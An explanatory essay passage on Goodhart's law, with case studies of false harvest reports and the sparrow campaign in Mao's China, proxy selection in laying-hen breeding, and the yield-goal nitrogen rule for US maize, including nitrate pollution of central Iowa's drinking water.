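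But Mao had also made it dangerous to tell the truth. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap and the false reports. Mao purged him, and frightened officials went on reporting large harvests. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, while Fan and colleagues note that his letter to Mao did not mention one. China's leaders heard the warning about false yields before the state collected grain from the 1959 harvest, but ignored it.

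The evidence best fits the view that leaders had heard of hunger, badly underestimated it and punished the people who could have corrected them. This differs from the Soviet case, in which the leadership chose an inflated measure, but China's leaders were still at fault, along with the officials who reported false figures.

### Close planting

The demand for higher yields also changed how people farmed. According to the encyclopedia article *Four Pests campaign*, Mao issued eight pieces of farming advice in December 1958, supposedly on scientific grounds, and most of them reduced output. One was close planting, which meant setting seedlings much closer together than farmers normally did.

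The idea came largely from Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who wrongly taught that plants of the same species do not compete with one another, which would mean that twice as many plants give twice the harvest. Neighbouring plants compete for light, water and nutrients, so each plant produces less grain as the field becomes more crowded.

A simple model shows what happens. Let D be the number of plants per square metre, and suppose that each plant gives 3 – D/100 grams of grain. The yield in grams per square metre is then

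D × (3 – D/100).

With 100 plants, each gives 2 grams and the yield is 200 grams, or 2 tonnes per hectare. With 150 plants the yield rises to 225 grams, so a farmer who tries slightly closer planting will see a gain. With 250 plants it falls to 125 grams, whereas Lysenko's theory would have predicted 500. The field has also used two and a half times as much seed, which people could have eaten.

This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which a rule that works over a modest range breaks down far outside it. A small trial would have exposed the mistake within one season, but only if someone had been free to report the result. The amount of grain lost to close planting is uncertain, and An and colleagues' breakdown does not list it separately.

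### The campaign against sparrows

In 1955, while the government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao, correctly, that sparrows ate grain. Mao put the birds on a list of four pests to wipe out, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Campaigning for Extinction* that sparrows were listed only because they ate grain, whereas the other three were listed because they spread disease.

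Sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, such as locusts and rice planthoppers. Suppose a sparrow eats 3 kilograms of grain a year, and the insects it catches would have destroyed 5 kilograms. Someone who counts only the grain it eats will expect to gain 3 kilograms by killing the bird, but the harvest will be 2 kilograms smaller. Counting the grain more carefully would not help, because the mistake is leaving out the insects.

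Killing sparrows was an easy mistake to make, because a farmer can see a bird eating grain but not the crop damage it prevents by eating insects. The two effects also come at different times of year. Sparrows live mostly on grain and other crops in winter, and eat far more insects in spring and summer, when insects can make up 70–80% of what the young birds eat. Killing sparrows may do more harm than their diet suggests, because the insects that survive go on to breed.

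Biologists warned against killing sparrows at the time. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring in birds from abroad. Zhu asked for more research before deciding whether sparrows did more harm than good. Mao went ahead with the campaign, and from 1958 millions of people destroyed nests, smashed eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. When some birds took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, people with drums surrounded it for two days, and the staff had to clear away the dead sparrows with shovels.

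The usual estimate is that the campaign killed two billion sparrows. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with one of the study's co-authors, says researchers distrust this figure because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate their kills too. But the birds almost vanished, and in 1959 insects stripped the leaves from trees in many cities. That November the party secretary of the Academy sent Mao a report on the benefits and harms of sparrows, with data on what they ate. In March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation.

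### What the loss of the sparrows cost

Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, and the official harvest figures were unreliable, so Frank and colleagues needed a substitute for each. For the birds, they used a habitat model that scores each county by how closely its climate, soil and altitude match those of places where birdwatchers record sparrows today. A county with a high score probably had more sparrows to lose. Provinces with higher scores also tended to report more kills per square kilometre, which gives the model some support, although the relationship is loose.

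For harvests they used county gazetteers, local histories that committees compiled from archives in the 1990s, when nobody's career depended on the yields of 1958. Their sample covers 610 rural counties, of which 421 grew rice and 495 wheat. They then compared changes in output in counties with high and low scores, using the equation

output = β × sparrow score + county effect + year effect + error.

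The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as soil quality, and the year effect removes changes common to all counties. The coefficient β varies by year and measures how much output in high-scoring counties had changed since 1957 relative to low-scoring ones. Output in the two groups followed broadly similar trends before 1958. From 1958 to 1961, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a loss of 5.3% in rice output and 8.7% in wheat output.

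The main risk in such a comparison is that counties with many sparrows may have suffered more from some other part of the Great Leap. Frank and colleagues found no sign that these counties cut their sown area more than others, and their results held after they accounted for steel production, farm machinery and how well the land suited each crop. They also expected insects to do less damage to sweet potatoes, which grow underground. Sweet potato output rose in these counties, but mostly after 1960, when the government let peasants grow the crop for themselves, so the rise is weak evidence about the worst years. The estimates for single years are also rather imprecise, and the study has no direct data on insects because nobody recorded outbreaks systematically.

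Frank and colleagues calculate from these differences that killing the sparrows reduced China's harvests by about 23 million tonnes of rice and 4 million tonnes of wheat between 1959 and 1961, or 19.6% of the national loss in crop output during the famine. The comparison between counties is reasonably strong evidence that the campaign reduced harvests, but the national total also assumes that losses rise linearly with the sparrow score from zero upwards. The 19.6% also does not fit with An and colleagues' percentages, which already account for almost the whole decline without including sparrows. The two groups may be attributing some of the same losses to different causes, An and colleagues to hunger or weather and Frank and colleagues to insects.

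Using the same method, Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign caused 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of all deaths in the famine years. This figure depends heavily on the result for 1960, when a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people. When they pool the years 1958 to 1961, the score's estimated effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect is clearer when they instead split the counties into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, with 5.1 more deaths per 1,000 people in the high-scoring half.

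Rice losses were greatest in 1960 and 1961 and wheat losses in 1961, but most of the extra deaths came in 1960. Frank and colleagues attribute this mismatch to grain procurement. The government expected harvests to improve once the sparrows were gone, and until 1961 it demanded more grain from the counties where the birds had been most common. In 1960 Tan was still claiming that the campaign had succeeded and that yields were rising steadily. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have killed so many people if the state had not also taken more of the remaining grain.

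## Breeding hens for egg records

Chinese officials invented their record yields, and poor statistics hid much of the damage. Experiments in breeding hens are a cleaner test of Goodhart's law, because researchers counted the eggs honestly and a hen can't change her behaviour to meet a target she doesn't know about. In two long experiments, researchers recorded both the goal and the proxy.

An egg farmer wants a flock that lays well for as long as the farmer keeps it. Breeders can influence this only by choosing which birds become parents. One proxy they have used is the number of eggs a hen lays early in her laying life. Another is her own egg count, whatever happens to the hens around her.

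### Judging hens on part of a year

Breeders use part-year egg counts to save time. Ayyagari, Mohapatra and colleagues (1980) explain in *Selection for Egg Production on Part Records* that an early count is a less accurate guide than a full one, but that raising new generations sooner more than makes up for this.

In *A genetic study of partial egg production records*, Mostageer, Ezzeldin and colleagues studied 950 Fayoumi hens in Egypt, which matured late and didn't complete a full year of laying until they were about 90 weeks old. They estimated that selecting on eggs laid up to 44 weeks would raise the full-year count 34% more per generation than selecting on the full-year count itself, and about two and a half times as fast per year. The short record did better even per generation because the full-year count had a heritability of only 0.09, meaning that just 9% of the variation between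 birds came from genetic effects they pass on to their offspring.

Several part-year egg counts in this flock had a genetic correlation above 0.8 with the full-year count, which means largely the same genes raised both. But nobody had ever selected these birds for any trait, so the figures couldn't show what would happen to the correlation over many generations of selection.

Morris (1963), in *Continuous selection for egg production using short-term records*, reported on an Australian flock of White Leghorns, a common laying breed, in a breeding experiment that began in 1947. The breeders chose parents by the number of eggs laid between a hen's first egg and 31 May. This count rose by about three eggs a generation and was still rising when the experiment ended. The total up to 72 weeks of age also rose at first, but then levelled off because a fall in the number of eggs laid after 1 June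 cancelled the earlier gain.

Morris found no sign that natural selection was counteracting the breeders' selection or that the early count had become less heritable. The selection was working by the usual standards of a breeding programme, so someone who looked only at the early count would have had no reason to stop.

### The formula for a correlated response

Geneticists call a change in one trait that results from selecting on another a correlated response. Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula

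change in later laying = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂.

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average early count exceeds the flock's. The heritabilities of early and later laying are h₁² and h₂², the genetic correlation between the two traits is r, and the standard deviation of later laying is σ₂.

In the formula, the parents exceed the average early count by i × σ₁ but pass on only the heritable share, h₁², so their offspring gain i × h₁² × σ₁ early eggs. The genetic correlation determines how much of this gain carries over to later laying, and in which direction. Converting from the scale of early laying to that of later laying replaces σ₁ and one h₁ with σ₂ and h₂.

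Suppose that i is 1, both square roots are 0.5 and later laying has a standard deviation of 20 eggs. The change in later laying is then 5 × r eggs per generation. A genetic correlation of 0.6 gives a gain of 3 eggs, and one of –0.2 gives a loss of 1. If the early count has a standard deviation of 12 eggs, its own gain is 1 × 0.25 × 12 = 3 eggs in every case:

| Genetic correlation | Early eggs | Later eggs | Total per generation |
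|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| –0.2 | +3 | –1 | +2 |
| –0.6 | +3 | –3 | 0 |

With these invented figures, a slightly negative correlation slows progress but doesn't stop it. The correlation has to be strongly negative to produce Morris's result, in which the total didn't change.

Breeders can't read this correlation directly from the birds' records. In one of Walsh's examples, the chosen parents are 10 units above average on one trait and 5 above on a second, which has a heritability of 0.3. The second trait may rise, fall or stay the same in their offspring. Breeders can't assume it will rise by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, because the parents may owe both advantages to something they can't pass on, such as a good spot in the hen house.

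Morris suspected that the genetic correlation between early and later laying in the Australian flock had changed from positive to negative during the selection, but could not confirm this statistically. The change is plausible because selection soon makes genes that help both early and later laying common throughout the flock. Most of the remaining differences between birds then come from genes that help one at the expense of the other. General results on proxies also allow for a correlation that disappears when the proxy is maximised.

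A hen can also raise her early egg count by starting to lay sooner, which gives her more days to lay before the count ends, even if she lays no faster. Ayyagari and colleagues cite calculations that selecting on the number of eggs laid up to a fixed age is three to five times as effective at bringing forward the first egg as selecting on the rate of laying.

### A flock in which the early count worked

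Selecting hens for early egg production doesn't always reduce later laying. Poggenpoel, Ferreira and colleagues (1996), in *Response to long-term selection for egg production in laying hens*, selected White Leghorns from 1962 to 1990 and measured genetic change against an unselected line. For the first ten generations, they chose birds almost entirely by how many eggs they had laid by 273 days of age. That count rose by 3.07 eggs a year, and the number laid between 273 and 497 days rose by 2.43 eggs a year.

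But the eggs became smaller. The average weight of a hen's first ten eggs fell by 0.82 grams a year. The researchers had estimated a genetic correlation of –0.37 between early egg number and egg weight, but the observed decline implied –0.97. Since the expected change in egg weight is proportional to this correlation, egg weight fell about 2.6 times as fast as the estimate implied. When the researchers put more emphasis on egg size in later generations, the eggs grew heavier again, but egg numbers stopped rising or fell slightly.

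Ayyagari and colleagues say that most experiments support using part-year records to improve annual laying. They include even Morris's experiment, presumably because of its early gains. Commercial hens also kept improving. *Genetic changes in the performance of egg laying strains of hens* (Polkinghorne, 1981) found a gain of about 1.7 eggs a year per hen housed in South Australian tests between 1966 and 1978. Morris's flock therefore shows that an early count can stop working as a target, but not that it usually does. Breeders can check whether it has stopped working by continuing to count eggs after the selection period ends.

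### When the best layer harms her cage-mates

A hen's own egg count can mislead a breeder even if it covers her whole life. Suppose nine hens share a cage and would each lay 200 eggs if none were aggressive. But one is aggressive and takes more of the feed, so she lays 10 more eggs and each of the others lays 5 fewer. The breeder sees one hen with 210 eggs and eight with 195, and breeds from the one with 210. Once every hen in the cage is like her, each lays 10 more eggs because of her own aggression and 40 fewer because of the other eight, for a total of 170.

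*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) traces the theory to the geneticist Griffing, who showed that choosing the best individuals can make the whole group worse if the genes that help a bird also harm its companions. His remedy was to keep relatives together and select whole groups. An aggressive hen then harms her own relatives, which makes her family less likely to be selected.

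Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried this with White Leghorns in an experiment that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each father together and then kept or rejected the whole family. The results changed greatly between the second generation and the sixth:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
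| Eggs per living hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row divides all the eggs by the number of hens placed in the cages at the start, so it takes account of hens that died. Longer lives alone account for most of the gain, roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs, because 348 days at the old rate of laying would have produced about 181 eggs.

Muir kept the unselected control hens one to a cage, where 9.1% died in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore survived in groups about as well as hens with no companions to peck them. But Muir had no unselected hens in groups to compare them with over the same years, so better care or feed could explain some of the improvement.

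In a later experiment, Muir and colleagues compared the group-selected hens with the unselected control line and a commercial line from the same original stock. Breeders had developed the commercial line for another 20 years, judging birds by their output in single cages. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the controls. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of them had died, compared with 54% of the controls and 89% of the commercial hens.

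The egg counts from single cages were accurate but left out a hen's effect on her neighbours. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses*, found no differences in everyday behaviour among the three lines when young adults were kept in single cages. In twelve-hen cages, the group-selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most. But in paired contests, group-selected males were more aggressive than control males. Muir had selected families that did well in group cages, which isn't quite the same as selecting gentle birds.

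Twenty years of commercial breeding may have changed more than aggression, so the comparison can't prove that judging birds in single cages caused all the extra deaths. Muir and colleagues describe a quail experiment that isolates the effect better. The researchers used the same method to select individual quail for body weight in two lines, both kept in cages of sixteen, but grouped one line by family and the other at random. Selection raised weight about ten times as much in the family cages as in the random ones, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random ones.

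### How far this applies to commercial flocks

The 89% mortality is a poor guide to death rates on ordinary egg farms. Muir and colleagues left the hens' beaks intact and the lights fully on so that pecking would go unchecked, whereas commercial farms usually trim beaks and dim the lights. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites death rates of 22–37% among crossbred hens with intact beaks and 2–3% among trimmed hens of the same crosses. Trimming prevents most of these deaths, but it injures the birds and can leave them in lasting pain.

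Farms also mostly use crosses between lines, while Muir selected within a single line. When a breeder crossed the group-selected birds with a commercial line, the offspring's mortality and aggression were closer to those of the commercial parent. Breeders might therefore have to select both parent lines for how they behave in groups, or test the crossbred birds. Early signs suggested that the selected birds also did better in large floor pens, but Muir and colleagues call for more research on whether gains made in cages carry over to other housing. The question matters more now that the European Union has banned bare battery cages.

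Breeding directly against mortality has mostly worked badly. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives a heritability for mortality of only 3–10% and points out that the usual methods ignore a hen's effect on her group-mates. According to *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits*, the genes of a hen's group-mates account for 33–76% of the heritable variation in how long hens with intact beaks survive.

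### What breeders select for now

Breeding companies now pay close attention to the later months that Morris's breeders left out. The German company Lohmann Breeders (2025) divides the laying cycle into phases and estimates the genetic correlations between important traits. It lists persistent laying, survival and egg quality among the factors that determine how long a farmer should keep a flock. Hendrix Genetics' *Egg quality starts with genetics* reports that the company records all its pure-line birds up to 100 weeks of age and measures eggshell strength late in life. Zootecnica International, a poultry magazine, describes the aim as a hen that can lay 500 eggs in a 100-week cycle.

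Breeders can keep these long records because they no longer have to wait for them before choosing parents. In genomic selection, they use the records of earlier birds to predict a chick's merit from its DNA. Muir and colleagues report that this cut the time between generations in one commercial test from two years to about six months. Büttgen, Simianer and Pook (2025) point out in *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs* that genomic selection is especially useful for males, which have no laying record of their own. But the prediction is also a proxy. In simulations it becomes much less accurate soon after selection starts, so breeders must keep recording real birds to update it.

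Short records are still used elsewhere. In *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025) selected Egyptian hens over four generations using egg records from their first 90 days of laying.

Companies also say they select for survival and behaviour. Lohmann Breeders' *Breeding for the long run* describes tests of pure lines and crosses in single cages, family groups and aviaries, which are multi-level barns where hens move about freely. Conference slides by Preisinger, a layer geneticist, show a nest box that identifies each hen by a transponder, so breeders can count her eggs while she lives in a flock. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes breeders placing groups of sisters on different farms and scoring their survival and temperament. Some breeders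 also select for beak shape. According to *Innovative Layer Genetics* (2020), its heritability is 0.10–0.25, so selecting for it can reduce the risk of severe cannibalism.

These accounts come largely from companies that sell hens. According to Preisinger's slides, each company sets its own priorities, and a list of traits doesn't show how many eggs a company would give up for a lower death rate.

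Hens draw calcium from their bones to make eggshells, and many break the keel, the ridge of the breastbone. *Genetic architecture of bone strength and composition in White Leghorn laying hens* cites studies in which the share of hens with a broken keel ranged from 3% at the start of laying to as much as 97% near the end. A longer laying cycle may therefore be better for the farmer than for the hen.

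Breeding hens to lay more eggs is probably one cause of keel bone fractures. *Comparison of keel bone traits, eggshell production, and physiological parameters* found fractures in 5 of 12 commercial hens and in none of 26 birds from two types that lay few eggs. The sample is small, but *Keel bone damage and associated physiological parameters in traditional chicken breeds* reports the same pattern across most studies. It also notes that within one commercial line, the number of eggs a hen laid was not strongly linked to her bone strength. *Genetic analysis of keel bone fractures in laying hens* reports that new fractures level off or decline after about 49 weeks, while hens are still laying well, so high output can't be the only cause.

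Estimates of the heritability of bone strength range from 0.19 to 0.59, which is enough for selection to work. However, bones are hard to measure in large numbers of live birds. Breeders can feel the keel by hand or use ultrasound on a wing bone, but Sallam, Göransson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of digital phenotypes of keel bone in layer chickens*, say that the lack of a reliable automated measure has made selection against fractures difficult. They X-rayed 1,051 commercial hens, measured the keels in the images with software, and then dissected the birds to see how well the measurements matched the damage. Breeders who select on such an X-ray score will need to repeat that check in later generations.

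## Nitrogen fertiliser set by yield goals

For about fifty years, many American maize farmers have based the amount of nitrogen they apply on the harvest they hope for. The usual rule is 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per acre for each bushel (56 pounds of grain) they hope that acre will yield. These harvests are real, unlike the ones Chinese officials invented in 1958. But even an accurate yield can leave out something important, as the egg counts of single caged hens do.

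Farmers want profit, and people who drink from rivers downstream of their fields want clean water. Yield doesn't measure water quality, and it is a fair proxy for profit only until the last few bushels cost more to grow than they sell for.

### Where the 1.2 came from

The rule goes back to George Stanford, a soil scientist at the US Department of Agriculture who wanted farmers to use enough nitrogen without wasting it. In *Rationale for Optimum Nitrogen Fertilization in Corn Production*, Stanford (1973) reported that the average nitrogen rate on fertilised maize in the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, rose by about 83% between 1964 and 1970.

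Stanford's idea was to work out how much nitrogen a crop contains, subtract what the soil provides and apply the rest. He concluded that a maize plant near its maximum yield is about 1.2% nitrogen by dry weight. Each bushel of grain comes with roughly 99 pounds of dry matter, including the stalk and leaves, so the plant has to take up about 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel. Rodriguez and Bullock (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Stanford’s “1.2 Rule” for Nitrogen Fertilizer Recommendation*, write the resulting rule as

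fertiliser = 1.2 × yield goal – nitrogen from the soil – adjustment for the previous crop.

Many people dropped the subtractions. Ferguson, Balboa and colleagues (2025) complain in *Nitrogen for Corn* that growers still believe the University of Nebraska recommends 1.2 pounds of fertiliser per bushel. They write that the university has never recommended this, because 1.2 pounds is the crop's total uptake per bushel and the soil always supplies some of it. Other states' recommendations were closer to what growers believe. According to Ohio State University Extension, Ohio recommended 1.21 pounds per bushel from the 1970s until 2005, with an adjustment for the previous crop.

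The number was also weakly supported. Rodriguez, Bullock and Boerngen (2019), in *The Origins, Implications, and Consequences of Yield-Based Nitrogen Fertilizer Management*, re-examined Stanford's derivation and found very little data, questionable omissions and hardly any statistical analysis, some of it faulty. They don't much blame the advisers who adopted the rule, because farmers needed some guidance and a rough rule was an understandable substitute for expensive field trials.

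In the 2015 paper, Rodriguez and Bullock tested the 1.2% figure using data from Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi that Stanford had relied on, and from later trials in Nebraska. They estimated the percentage of nitrogen in the plants at the point where yield stopped rising. The estimates ranged from 0.62% to 0.86%, and the statistical tests rejected 1.2% in all four states.

They calculate that the rule would cost an Alabama farmer $34 an acre. This looks too high, because they multiply 1.2 by the combined weight of grain and stalks, while farmers apply the rule to grain alone. For the 80 bushels in the Alabama example, the rule gives 96 pounds of nitrogen when the estimated need is 51, which wastes about $19 an acre.

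Rodriguez and Bullock also write that the rule makes economic sense only under two conditions. Yield would have to rise in a straight line as the farmer added nitrogen and then abruptly level off, so that prices made no difference to the best rate. A field that could yield twice as much would also have to need exactly twice the nitrogen.

### Does the best rate follow yield?

The economic optimum is the nitrogen rate at which the last pound applied adds just enough yield to cover its cost. Researchers find it by applying different amounts to neighbouring plots and fitting a curve to the yields.

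*The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations* (Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues, 2022) describes ten years of trials in Illinois in which, contrary to the rule, the higher-yielding soils needed less nitrogen. Rich prairie soils in the centre and north of the state produced 197 bushels per acre with 133 pounds of nitrogen, while soils in the south produced 144 bushels with 155 pounds. A yield-based rate would have been about 65 pounds too high on the prairie soils and 20 pounds too low in the south. Across 284 trials in central Illinois, the optimum rate ranged from 42 to 276 pounds and did not correlate with yield.

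This happens because the soil also supplies nitrogen to the crop. Microbes release nitrogen as they break down organic matter, and they release more of it in the moist conditions that also help maize to grow. Soils rich in organic matter also tend to hold more water and give higher yields. A bigger crop contains more nitrogen, but much of the extra comes from the soil rather than from added fertiliser.

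Weather weakens the link between yield and nitrogen need even within a single field. In *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum*, Thorburn, Biggs and colleagues (2024) simulated an experiment near Ames, Iowa, in which researchers had grown maize in the same way for 16 years. The optimum nitrogen rate varied from 144 to 212 kilograms per hectare (about 128 to 189 pounds per acre), and yield explained only 26% of that variation. The optimum was 147 kilograms in 2001, when the yield was 6.6 tonnes per hectare, and 144 kilograms in 2007, when the yield was 9.8 tonnes.

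The amount of nitrogen lost through drainage or as gas varied greatly from year to year, so even a perfect harvest forecast would not have been enough to work out how much to apply. These results come from a model, but its predicted yields were typically within about 12% of measured yields.

The yield gain from fertiliser, meaning the difference in yield between a fertilised and an unfertilised plot, is a more promising predictor. Ordóñez, White and colleagues (2025) found in *Delta yield predicts nitrogen fertilizer requirements for corn in US production systems* that it predicts how much nitrogen maize needs. The gain excludes the yield that the soil would have supported anyway. However, a farmer can only measure it at harvest, long after buying the fertiliser.

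The yield goal differs from Goodhart's money equation, which worked until the Bank of England relied on it, because yield was probably never a good guide to fertiliser need across different fields. Farmers and advisers took a true statement about how much nitrogen plants contain and used it to answer a different question, how much fertiliser a field needs.

### What the last pounds cost

Suppose that N pounds of nitrogen per acre give a yield, in bushels, of

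100 + N – 0.0025N²

up to N = 200, where yield reaches a plateau of 200 bushels. Nitrogen costs $0.50 a pound and maize sells for $5 a bushel.

Each extra pound of nitrogen adds 1 – 0.005N bushels, which sell for 5 – 0.025N dollars. Setting this equal to the pound's $0.50 cost gives N = 180. Beyond that point, each extra pound costs more than the grain it adds is worth. A farmer with a goal of 200 bushels who follows the popular rule literally applies 1.2 × 200 = 240 pounds.

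| Nitrogen, pounds | Yield, bushels | Sales | Cost of nitrogen | Sales minus nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 184 | $920 | $60 | $860 |
| 180 | 199 | $995 | $90 | $905 |
| 200 | 200 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| 240 | 200 | $1,000 | $120 | $880 |

Going from 180 to 200 pounds of nitrogen an acre costs $10 and adds one bushel, worth $5. The next 40 pounds cost $20 and add nothing. The rule costs this farmer $25 an acre, but the farmer can't see the loss in the harvest, because it meets the goal of 200 bushels. A more hopeful farmer who aimed for 220 would apply 264 pounds, still get 200, and might blame the weather for the shortfall.

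Accounting for the soil's nitrogen in the formula doesn't fix the problem here. The unfertilised field yields 100 bushels, so at 1.2 pounds a bushel the soil must have supplied 120 pounds. Subtracting this from 240 leaves 120 pounds, which is too little because the crop doesn't take up all the fertiliser the farmer spreads.

The harvested crop removes little of the surplus nitrogen. At 1.2 pounds per bushel, the one extra bushel accounts for about 1 of the 60 pounds by which the rule exceeds the best rate. *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* (Palmero, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fields lose 50–70% of all the nitrogen applied to them, including at sensible rates. Some of the lost nitrogen washes into groundwater and rivers as nitrate, and some escapes into the air as ammonia, which helps to form fine particles,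 or as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

### Maximum return to nitrogen

In the mid-2000s a group of Midwestern universities began basing nitrogen recommendations on trial results instead of trying to predict each field's yield. Nafziger and colleagues explain the method, called maximum return to nitrogen. For each trial, researchers fit a curve of yield against nitrogen rate. At each rate, they multiply the yield gain over no fertiliser by the price of maize and subtract the cost of the nitrogen. They then average these returns across all the trials in a region and recommend the rate with the highest average.

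For maize grown after soybeans in central Illinois, with the prices in the example above, this came to 181 pounds an acre. Unlike a rate set by yield goal, the recommendation also changes with prices. When nitrogen costs $1.25 a pound, the best rate falls to 141 pounds. A farmer who stayed at 181 would spend an extra $50 an acre on nitrogen to grow about $33 worth of additional grain.

Seven Corn Belt states use the method, but Nafziger and colleagues admit that farmers have been slow to accept it, because its rates are well below those based on yield goals. It also gives one rate for a whole region, and in 78 of the 284 central Illinois trials (27%), the optimum was above the recommended 181 pounds.

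Maximum return to nitrogen accounts for the farmer's costs but not for costs to others, such as those from pollution. Nafziger and colleagues tried to account for pollution by doubling the price of any nitrogen above each trial's optimum. This lowered the recommended rate by 13 pounds and the farmer's return by $8 an acre. They chose the size of the penalty only as an illustration, and nobody has settled what it should be.

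### Why farmers apply extra

When nobody knows the right rate in advance, farmers have a reasonable argument for going above the recommended one. In the worked example, applying 60 pounds too much costs $25 an acre, while applying 60 pounds too little costs $45.

Suppose a very wet spring washes away 60 pounds before the crop can use them. A farmer who applied 180 pounds is left with 120 and makes $830 after paying for nitrogen. One who applied 240 is left with 180 and makes $875. The extra 60 pounds therefore add $45 to profit in a wet year and reduce it by $25 in an ordinary one, so applying 240 is more profitable on average than applying 180 only if more than 36% of years have wet springs. If one year in five does, the best single rate is 192 pounds, so some extra nitrogen is worth applying as insurance, but less than the yield goal calls for.

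The Illinois trials had similar results. A farmer in central Illinois who wanted a 95% chance of applying enough nitrogen would need almost 240 pounds an acre. With nitrogen at $1 a pound, Nafziger and colleagues calculate that this would lose the farmer about $52 an acre compared with the recommended rate. Ferguson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to guard against a shortage: applying some of the nitrogen during the season, using sensors that show how the crop is doing.

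Farmers were also right that the optimum nitrogen rate for maize was rising, which experts had missed. Baum, Sawyer and colleagues (2025), in *The optimum nitrogen fertilizer rate for maize in the US Midwest*, combined 379 long-term and 176 short-term experiments and found that the economic optimum had risen by 2.7 kilograms per hectare a year. Roepke (2025), in *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades*, puts the increase at about 1.2% a year over three decades. "Farmers knew optimum rates were increasing before we did," Michael Castellano, one of the researchers, told AgriNews (2025). Recommendations based on old trials had become too low. In southern Illinois, the recommended rate rose from 171 pounds in 2015 to 200 in 2021 because of new data.

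Iowa has since replaced the regional rate with one that depends on the field. In February 2025 the state began promoting N-FACT, a free tool that takes account of several conditions on each field, according to the Iowa Department of Agriculture and Land Stewardship's *Secretary Naig Encourages Farmers to Use N-FACT Tool* (2025). The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, which runs the tool, says more than 7,000 people have used it. It estimates that Iowa farmers could save $432 million a year by following the tool instead of the older recommendations, though that saving need not mean less nitrogen overall. Iowa's livestock farmers still use yield goals to plan how much manure they spread, so The Manure Scoop's *Comparing N-FACT to the Yield Goal Method* (2025) compares the two methods.

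### Nitrate in central Iowa

The Des Moines and Raccoon rivers supply much of the drinking water for the Des Moines area, and they drain some of the most heavily farmed land in the country. Polk County, which includes the city, commissioned 16 researchers to find out where the rivers' pollution comes from. Iowa Public Radio (2025) reported their estimates of the sources of nitrogen:

| Source | Share of nitrogen in the two rivers |
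|---|---|
| Farm fertiliser | about 40% |
| Manure | about 20% |
| Nitrogen-fixing crops, mainly soybeans | 20% |
| Deposition from the air | about 18% |
| Developed land and treated sewage | 2% |

Some of the nitrogen that falls from the air also began as fertiliser or manure. Researchers calculated that 13% of the nitrogen applied to fields in the area ends up in the rivers, according to Iowa PBS's *Study* (2025).

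In June 2025 Central Iowa Water Works banned lawn watering for about 600,000 people, the first such ban in the region (*CIWW Issues Lawn Watering Ban Effective Immediately*). The authority had already been running its nitrate removal plant for more than 55 days. Its director told Radio Iowa that there was plenty of water in the rivers, but the treatment plants couldn't clean it as fast as customers were using it. Hanson (2025), in *Lawn watering is now banned for more than a half-million central Iowans*, reported that river nitrate was at its highest since 2013 and that treated water contained around nine parts per million, just under the federal limit of ten. The ban lasted until 7 August.

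Central Iowa Water Works imposed a second lawn-watering ban on 8 June 2026 and lifted the last restrictions on 27 July (Central Iowa Water Works, 2026). By then the nitrate removal plant had run for 193 days, which comes to about $3 million at the running cost of $16,000 a day reported in WHO Radio's *Central Iowa Lawn Watering Ban Expected to Continue* (2025). The authority is also planning more than $1.2 billion of work on the region's water system, though not all of it is because of nitrate. Smaller towns have had nitrate problems too. Iowa recorded 36 nitrate-related drinking water violations in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025* (2026).

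Nitrate can harm people if a town doesn't remove it from drinking water. Palmero and colleagues cite research linking it to a higher risk of cancer and birth defects. Central Iowa's treated water stayed within the legal limit throughout both bans, so the burden there fell mainly on water customers, who had no say in how much fertiliser farmers used.

The 1.2 rule alone does not explain these events. Iowa's universities had recommended lower rates for almost twenty years, and the weather mattered a great deal. Axios' *Ethanol's role in Iowa's nitrate crisis* (2025) describes how nitrate built up in the fields during a record drought until heavy rain washed it out in 2025. Iowa State University Extension and Outreach's *How Much Nitrogen Are Iowa Soils Supplying This Year?* (2026) points out that soils also released a lot of nitrogen that year, so maize often needed less fertiliser than usual.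 Farmers who applied their normal rate would have left more nitrogen unused.

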